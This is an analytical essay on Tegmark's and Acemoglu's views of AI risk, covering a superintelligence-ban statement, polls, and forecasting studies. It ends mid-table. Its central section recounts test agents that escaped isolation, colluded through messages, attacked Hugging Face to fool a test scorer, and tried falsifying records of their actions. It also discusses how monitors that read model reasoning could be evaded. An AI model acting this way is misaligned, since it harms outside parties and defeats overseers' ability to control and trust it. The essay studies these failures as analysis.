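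In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists published "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), nearly 2,000 people signed within days. Acemoglu, who signed, wrote that the industry's focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

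If he is right, pursuing superintelligence does harm even if no one achieves it, because companies that aim to build a substitute for people will design products that replace people along the way. So someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can still want to prohibit its pursuit. The demand for public support also fits his view that voters should decide what AI is for.

But a ban would do less for workers than Acemoglu wants, because a company could give up on superintelligence and still automate call centres. Signing is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that talk of existential threats distracts people, since press coverage of the statement was bound to mention extinction. He may think a text that puts economic obsolescence first is less of a distraction. His opinion of the technology has changed too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal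 democracy share the same crisis*, reports that in August 2026 he praised AI's work on mathematical proofs and said that anyone who still dismissed it as a "stochastic parrot" had their head in the sand. He still saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

Tegmark has moved towards Acemoglu's concerns. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he said that he didn't want his two-year-old son to be economically obsolete even if AI left him alive, and that this worry was a key reason the signatories were so varied. He has also backed "Replacement AI", a satirical campaign in San Francisco about firms that replace their workers. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns, much as Acemoglu does, against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

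### The poll

The institute released a survey alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", and another 34% said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. The institute cites the combined 64% in support of its statement, although the first group would presumably not want the ban lifted even if both conditions held. Another 16% gave answers that the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and 16% were content for development to go ahead.

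Tegmark claimed in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. That includes the roughly 11% who would let companies develop it through normal business processes and everyone who was unsure. The 64% figure is much fairer.

Before giving their opinions on its benefits and risks, people read a description of superhuman AI. It said that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many researchers thought they might follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. It added that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, but it puts an unfamiliar subject in dramatic terms. Waiting for proof of safety also seems to have no downside, because the option doesn't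 mention that a cure could arrive ten years late or that a rival country could build superhuman AI first.

Some respondents seem to have been confused. Asked to rate human extinction as a reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. Many of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

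The firm also found that 72% of people with high knowledge scores opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried, so the scores partly measured worry about AI as well as knowledge of it.

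Other surveys found similar caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither question asked about a ban, so these majorities should not be added to the 64%. The surveys are good evidence that Americans lean towards caution, but they don't show how many would still support a ban after hearing its possible downsides. If governments used polls to decide when a superintelligence had public support, the people who wrote the questions would strongly influence the answer.

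### Tool AI and the "suicide race"

Tegmark had described what he wants instead in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, which also criticized the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to develop powerful AI quickly and block its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined.

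Tegmark replied that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would probably build a machine that takes power from both sides. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His argument depends only on whether AGI arrives before a way to control it, not on how soon it arrives.

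Tegmark quoted a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". One reader objected that the winning move is for both countries to agree to stop, because a country that stops alone is still exposed to the other's machine. Suppose the American and Chinese projects each have an independent 30% chance of losing control of a system that then takes over the world. If both go ahead, the chance of a takeover is 51%. If only the United States stops, the chance falls to 30%, which is still more than half the original risk. Stopping alone may also give China a decisive lead if its project goes well. Whether it is worth doing depends on how an American president compares losing to machines with losing to China. Another reader thought this comparison was the real disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei, who worries more about permanent authoritarian rule.

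Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He would let companies develop it at full speed, subject to national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous tools. AGI would have to wait for approval, as new drugs do. Regulators expect the chance of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year, and he wants a similar numerical guarantee for AGI. The standards would cover development as well as sale for potentially uncontrollable systems. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow.

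Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they understand how pumps and valves work and how often these parts fail. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a large neural network, so in practice the standard would ban AGI until a scientific breakthrough. Tegmark accepts this and writes that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

A bigger difficulty is that he defines tool AI as controllable, which leaves regulators to find out whether a given system is a tool. The AI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 came from companies that sell such systems as tools. Customers will also pay for more independence, because a tool that needs constant supervision requires a salaried supervisor.

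Tool AI can also replace workers. One of Tegmark's examples is the self-driving car, which may save many lives but replaces taxi drivers. Acemoglu's favourite example is a program that helps electricians find faults. Both men praise tools, but Tegmark judges them by whether people can control them and Acemoglu by whether they make workers more valuable.

Tegmark often cites human cloning as proof that societies can give up profitable technology. He told The World that scientists and the public found it disgusting, and that it was stigmatised and eventually banned. But the United States has never passed a federal law against cloning people, so the example is better evidence that stigma works than that bans do. Cloning was also less tempting than AI, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up, while an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready.

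### Tegmark's probability

Tegmark told CBS News in September 2026 that the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%", assuming an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. If he means 70%, and the chance of such a race is 40%, the risk from that route is 28%, so a headline that gave his forecast as 70% would be far too high. Brooks's evidence about hands and balance suggests that billions of capable robots are a long way off, though people could lose control of software much sooner.

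He did not say how he arrived at the figure. He often compares humanity's position to that of animals that people dominate, and told The World that the rhinos people drove to extinction could not have understood how it happened. But people design, train and test AI systems before releasing them, whereas rhinos had no part in making people. The comparison supports the claim that a much cleverer machine would win a conflict, but does not show that there would be one.

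His evidence for a conflict is the state of safety research. He wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that companies mostly train language models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, and compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. This is his best support, because readers can check whether a convincing plan exists. But the lack of a plan today is weak evidence of what researchers will know in twenty years, so his figure of "way above 50%" is based on experienced judgement rather than measurement.

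### Objections to a ban

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought that supporters of the ban would not like any workable version of it once they saw it. Tegmark answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. thezvi describes the exchange.

Tegmark is right that a public demand can come before the details, but Ball's objection applies once somebody drafts a law. A factory inspector can find out a child's age, but nobody can tell by looking at a half-trained model whether it will become a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to measure something else, such as the computing power used in training or the model's scores on tests of hacking and AI research. Any such measure will stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, so legislators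 would have to decide which error is more acceptable.

Ball also worried about research. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "never", but he couldn't see how existing work would continue under a ban that lasts until somebody proves superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had taken the conditions for a concession to people like Ball. But the problem is real, because scientists can't test a superintelligence without building one. Any consensus would have to rest on theory or on weaker systems. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, as Brooks expects, experiments on them could eventually satisfy the first condition. If they don't, the ban might be permanent. That would suit 30% of Americans but not everyone who signed. Yoshua Bengio, for example, spoke in the press release of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence".

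Many people argue that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, answered that President Xi had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That agreement is encouraging, but neither country much wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons, and neither accepted inspections. A ban on superintelligence would require both to give up something they might badly want. Two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also signed, but they don't set their government's policy.

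Ball feared that a ban strong enough to bind every country would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed his criticism. Another participant replied that states already ban dangerous technologies without such an organisation. The inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons, for example, can't arrest anyone. However, their job is easier than enforcing a ban on superintelligence would be, because chemical weapons are of little use to a modern army and bring in no revenue.

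A ban on superintelligence would probably weaken the lead of today's top AI companies, since it would stop them first and give smaller firms time to catch up. Licences and audits for weaker systems are more likely to protect that lead, because OpenAI can afford a department of lawyers and a start-up can't. Tegmark's safety standards for tools would have this drawback.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a more general objection to "We Must Act Now". He wrote that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and complained that governments would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. This objection is stronger against Acemoglu's programme than against Tegmark's ban, because officials who want to steer AI towards good jobs must predict how firms will use each kind of product, while a ban can be justified by the belief that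 one kind could be disastrous and irreversible.

### Slowing down in 2026

The White House did not take such fears seriously when the statement came out. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from Tegmark's institute, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had dismissed the idea of existential risk and that David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

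The rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 slowed the companies more than the statement had. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it halted training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, unlike under a ban that lasts until scientists and the public agree.

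Tegmark had attacked Amodei's plan to scale quickly. In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed putting outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace is the one that addresses Tegmark's suicide race, and it still needs his competitors to agree.

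On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might catch a company breaking its own rules, but the accord doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

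Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After the November elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, a pause, and a national moratorium on data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027.

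These calls came after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving. Wang was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it.

Trump could veto the bill, and two thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. The bill's pause on advanced AI goes well beyond the 2025 statement, so a signatory such as Acemoglu could support a ban on superintelligence and oppose the bill without contradicting himself.

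## Two MIT readings of the 2026 rogue-agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Max Tegmark and Daron Acemoglu both took the attack as proof that something is badly wrong with the way companies build AI, but they disagreed about what is wrong.

### What the agents did

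An agent is a model that uses a computer to work on a task over many steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to obtain a hidden code by exploiting a specific weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it gives its public models because it wanted to know what the models could do.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that the company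 had never intended to release. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some may have been unsolvable, and the agents rarely gave up.

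Investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. People had first thought the agents went there for the answers, as Fortune (2026) reported in late July. But within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, according to Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title. They had also read about the test online, and expected the scorer to reject any code obtained that way. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its code.

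"Expected" is one of Minsky's suitcase words. Here it summarises the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In it, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and often that it was wrong. Some refused to join, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had six days at the company and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the models that had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the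 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the two questions that matter most to the dispute between Acemoglu and Tegmark.

### Tegmark's canary

Tegmark gave his reading on 30 July, four weeks before the reports came out, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He said that AI systems now have their own goals and can go out into the world to pursue them. He called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". He said it had not done enormous harm, but that AI companies say they want to build superintelligence and eventually give it robotic bodies.

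The day before, President Trump had said that he did not want to restrict American AI companies, because whoever wins with AI is going to win. Tegmark replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and take the rest of the world with them. He compared the situation to a zoo, where the humans are not the ones in the cages. He has argued since 2023 that companies in a race cannot stop on their own, and he wanted the government to inspect them as it inspects restaurants. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had just asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI, which Tegmark described as a request to build brakes in case people need them.

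The phrase "goals of their own" could mean that agents pursue a goal for days without anyone directing each step, and the reports confirm that they do. It could also mean that they have goals nobody gave them, which is less clear. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing a test, and most of what they did followed from it. They needed information and access, and Hugging Face seemed to have some. Arthur Samuel would have called the aim of getting them a subsidiary intention.

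But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and worked on whatever might help the group, while others adopted goals from fellow agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO", which it treated as permission. No person had chosen that goal or given that permission, so Tegmark's phrase is at least partly right.

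Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. The sacrifice was often small, because the recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their computing budget. They told some volunteers that they were going to fail anyway.

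In October Tegmark used the incident to support his comparison of superintelligence to a new species. According to InternetUA, he described how the agents cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and came into conflict. The investigators also saw cooperation and conflict. However, OpenAI had launched these agents itself, and their activity fell sharply once many of the runs, including the ringleaders', had ended. Tegmark's own definition of a species includes the ability to maintain itself, and these agents were far from being able to do that.

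Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had objected to this kind of comparison a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think people should see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being a separate species. Their comparison is also imperfect, because electricity, unlike an AI agent, cannot recruit helpers to get around a barrier.

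Tegmark's argument about conflict doesn't depend on the word "species". He imagines robots that decide to cover California with data centres, try to demolish houses, and treat the residents who resist as an obstacle. People keep horses because they like them or find them useful, he said, but destroy ants that get in the way. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to hold something they could use, not out of hostility, and this is the best support the incident gives Tegmark. But these agents were not cleverer than people, so the incident doesn't show that such a conflict would be impossible to stop.

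### Acemoglu's faulty car

Acemoglu offered a more ordinary explanation in September. He thinks the trouble lies in how companies train the models. In his essay *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, which Social Europe also published, he writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored".

Acemoglu thinks AI models learn flattery, overconfidence and cheating through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Companies need something they can score, so they use measures such as users' approval, time spent with the product, tasks completed and marks on standard tests. Each measure leaves out part of what people want. If users give higher ratings to praise, a model learns to praise a bad business plan. If a blank answer scores nothing, it learns to guess confidently. If only finished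 tasks count, it learns to make an unfinished task look finished.

Acemoglu suspects that these habits spread through a kind of overfitting, which normally means that a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. A company that wants a model to do legal work, programming and advanced mathematics usually retrains the whole model for each rather than building three separate systems, and each new skill may distort the others in ways nobody can foresee. He admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

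If he is right, the result is a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. He compares the Hugging Face agents to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, whereas he says most people see a supercar that wants to take the wheel because it is better than the driver. Companies have improved the engine because they can do that by adding computing power. He writes that perhaps nobody should drive the car until it is roadworthy.

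The evidence for his account of cheating is strong. He quotes an agent that wrote, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. OpenAI's analysis found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. This is reward hacking, the failure in Wiener's war game. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, blamed "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. Because two rival companies had the same problem, one careless team is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

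His suggestion about overfitting fits less well. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training sessions where it had allowed cooperation, and then cooperated in a test where it had not. That would mean they applied what they had learned too broadly, whereas an overfitted model would have trouble applying it in a new setting.

"Brittle" is also a doubtful word for the agents. They found previously unknown security weaknesses, divided up the work among hundreds of agents and achieved things that the investigators thought a single agent could not have done. When they put more effort into reasoning, they kept going rather than collapsing like a house of cards, and some tried riskier strategies. Their restraint failed but most of their abilities held up, although they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist.

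Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) supports another part of the diagnosis. It reports that major models still flatter people far more than humans do, and tend to answer confidently when they lack the knowledge. But it says companies have made progress on the problems they chose to prioritise, including keeping models within their guardrails. Flattery may therefore persist because it is good for business, rather than because nobody can train it away.

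### Gans's reply

Acemoglu returned to the subject in October, in the first of the public posts that Joshua Gans collected. He complained that people confuse intelligence with autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. Plants and insects behave that way too, he wrote, whereas intelligence is general and well adapted to its environment. This usage is reasonable but not very reassuring, because a swarm of locusts can strip a region of its crops without being intelligent in his sense.

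Gans answered that the agents were a case of "super AND distorted intelligence". His example was the paper-clip machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous and that Brooks had called impossible. Like Acemoglu's faulty car, Bostrom's machine is defective and doesn't think itself superior to its operator, but it is much more capable.

Acemoglu's supercar picture therefore does not fairly describe what Tegmark fears. The robots in the California story need only a building project and more power than the residents, not a wish to rule. Acemoglu could still reply that distorted training will stop companies from building such capable machines. That would be a real disagreement with Tegmark, but it is a prediction about engineering. The Hugging Face agents fit that prediction poorly, because their distorted training did not stop them from breaking into a well-known technology company.

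Gans also attacked Acemoglu's remedy, which is to keep AI systems within defined areas of work. He compared this to the way laboratories handle dangerous germs, and wrote that it would make sense to someone terrified of an epidemic but is "basically anti-experimentation". He argued that if governments had done it from the start, most people would never have used AI. He added that he was biased, because such a rule would probably have banned his own start-up. He also thought it odd that Acemoglu, whose latest book criticises experts who try to engineer society from above, wants to engineer AI that way.

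Gans overstates what confinement would prevent. Acemoglu wrote that he did not want to put AI "on cinder blocks", and lawyers could experiment freely with a system built for legal work. But Gans is right about uses nobody has thought of yet. A regulator can't approve an area of work before it exists, and people discovered much of what chatbots are good for by trying them on all kinds of tasks.

He would rather deal with problems after they appear, but the record of this incident is discouraging. The behaviour began in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the company's findings. A team at OpenAI noticed some of it late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that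 the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm.

This also weakens Brooks's argument that people will learn from weaker machines before stronger ones arrive. OpenAI did learn a lot, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Gans compares AI's distortions to people's, but a dishonest employee rarely persuades several hundred colleagues to join him within a day.

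### What each explanation predicts

Neither Tegmark nor Acemoglu has published a dated forecast about incidents like this one, but their explanations imply different things about the future.

| | Tegmark | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve and training stays the same | More serious incidents, because the agents can do more | More malfunctions, because people demand more of a distorted system |
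| Companies repair training and monitoring | Fewer incidents for now, but no assurance once machines are cleverer than people | People keep control |

Both men expect things to get worse, so the top row can't settle the argument. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something an outside evaluator might consider problematic. Without knowing how many tasks the models carried out, or how serious most of the cases were, nobody can say whether the problem is growing.

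Repairs are more informative, and the first results favour Acemoglu. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads what models write as they reason, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it was not running that monitoring on these tests.

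A hundredfold drop is less comforting when a company runs many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something, a hundredfold drop reduces their number from 1,000 to ten. Ten could still matter, since in July a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. The company also measured the drop itself, on a test it already knew to be a problem.

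Monitoring has a similar weakness because it depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents showed a strong interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts include small, successful tests of this. They were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They also did not disguise their reasoning. Acemoglu could reasonably argue that better monitoring would have caught them, while Tegmark could reasonably doubt that it would catch a more capable system with a reason to hide from people.

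OpenAI is also changing its training. It plans to reward models for stopping or asking for clarification when they recognise that a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. METR wants outsiders to investigate whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes address its root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and no results seem to have appeared. OpenAI halted training again in September, which suggests that it did not consider its August repairs sufficient.

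Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more worried than Acemoglu after studying the records. She wrote, as Mother Jones reported, that compared with the incidents of six months earlier this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is a personal impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. This is close to Acemoglu's explanation, but it is not very reassuring, because the same behavior would be useful for almost any difficult task.

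Tegmark told Democracy Now! that nobody has built AGI yet. He cited a paper he co-wrote that rated GPT-4 as 27% of the way there and GPT-5 as 57%. The two models came out 29 months apart, so progress at that rate would reach 100% in early 2029. That date is only a rough guide, because the last part may be much harder than the rest, or AI may speed up its own development. If Acemoglu is right about the house of cards, general ability should start to suffer well before then as companies add new skills.

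The best test would be to give a repaired, more capable model impossible tasks of a kind its developers had not prepared it for. If it stopped and reported that the tasks were impossible, and later models did the same, Acemoglu's confidence in better training would look justified. If it behaved well on familiar tests but found new ways to misbehave elsewhere, that would support Tegmark.

### Simpler measures and confined systems

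Acemoglu proposes that companies should simplify the measures they train models on, so that cheating is harder, and build systems for clearly defined areas of work. If a model does only legal work, he argues, its attempts to score well there shouldn't cause trouble elsewhere.

ExploitGym shows how simple measures can fail. OpenAI's measure was about as simple as possible, since an agent either had the right code or did not, and the agents learned to cheat it in four hours. OpenAI now plans to use more complicated measures that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. Acemoglu's advice works better where a right answer is hard to fake. For example, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line is simple and very hard to cheat. Few jobs have a comparable check, and legal work certainly does not.

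Confinement sounds much like tool AI, which Tegmark would let companies develop freely under safety standards. For confinement to work, a company would have to limit what a system can do, not just what it asks the system to do. The Hugging Face agents already had a narrow assignment in a single field, with a measure designed for it. They escaped because they had general abilities that the assignment didn't need, including the ability to organise one another.

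Acemoglu suggests either models built for one purpose or, more realistically, applications that use only some of a large general model's abilities. A purpose-built legal model would satisfy Tegmark, because it probably could not attack anyone. The limited applications would worry him, because the general model would still exist inside the company, and the July attack came from an internal model that no customer ever used. A specialised model can also be dangerous. One that only hacks would be confined in Acemoglu's sense but would still need Tegmark's stricter rules for dangerous tools.

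Acemoglu wants models designed to stop when a task is impossible or forbidden. Tegmark wants that too, but he also wants restraints on the companies. Acemoglu moves closer to Tegmark's position at the end of his essay, where he blames the race for AGI, faulty measures and hasty decisions about safety for making models increasingly dangerous. Companies in a race have little time to redesign their measures, so Acemoglu's remedy may need something like Tegmark's to give them that time. The two would still disagree about a general model that had passed every available test. Acemoglu might oppose it for the sake of workers and democracy, but his essay would give no reason to fear losing control of it. Tegmark would want proof that people could control it, which no test has yet provided.

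## What studies show about why people disagree on AI risk

Max Tegmark and Daron Acemoglu read about the same rogue AI agents and came to different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, found something similar in 2023, when it paid 22 people to argue about AI and extinction for eight weeks. The participants' views were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

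### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) chose eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all taken part in an earlier FRI tournament and put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The others were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

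FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. That is much narrower than what Acemoglu or Joseph Weizenbaum feared. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would count only if it kept population or output that low.

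The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate caused little of even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had issued a public statement warning of disaster.

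Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same words the other side used. FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common either view is.

### Scoring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. FRI wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. Staff and participants suggested about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

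An invented example shows how the scoring works. Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and Omar puts it at 20%. Clara thinks there is a 10% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, while Omar thinks the chance is 50%.

| | Clara's forecast of catastrophe | Omar's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| If the system copies itself | 5.5% | 30% | 24.5 points |
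| If none does | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5 points |

To average the last two gaps, FRI needs a single probability for the event, so it takes a value between the two people's own (the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives 25%). The expected gap is then

25% × 24.5 + 75% × 9.5 = 13.25 points

Answering the question would therefore close about 30% of their disagreement, mainly because Omar would worry less if nothing happened, while Clara was never very worried. FRI's actual score uses logarithms, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

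None of the real questions did nearly as well for a typical pair. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 points to 21.5 by FRI's account. (Averaging that pair's percentages as in the example gives 21.7, so the 21.5 seems to come from the logarithmic score.)

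Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%.

Some famous topics turned out not to be cruxes. Whether American growth averages 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to how the median forecaster on either side judged the risk of extinction, even though such growth would be very hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's productivity estimate. The participants also considered a year of world growth above 15% before 2070. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. An economy growing that fast would need very powerful AI, but it might also show that people had the AI under control.

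The Hugging Face attack does not seem to settle the METR question, because the agents' activity fell sharply once OpenAI's runs ended. It comes closer to settling another question, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power, for example by hacking. Sceptics had given this a 5% chance. OpenAI halted training after its agents misbehaved, which may or may not count as disabling a system. If it does, both groups' forecasts of catastrophe would be higher and the gap between them would be wider. The median sceptic's forecast would be 0.20% instead of 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's would be 30% instead of about 18%.

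### A thousand years

The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of them.

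| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
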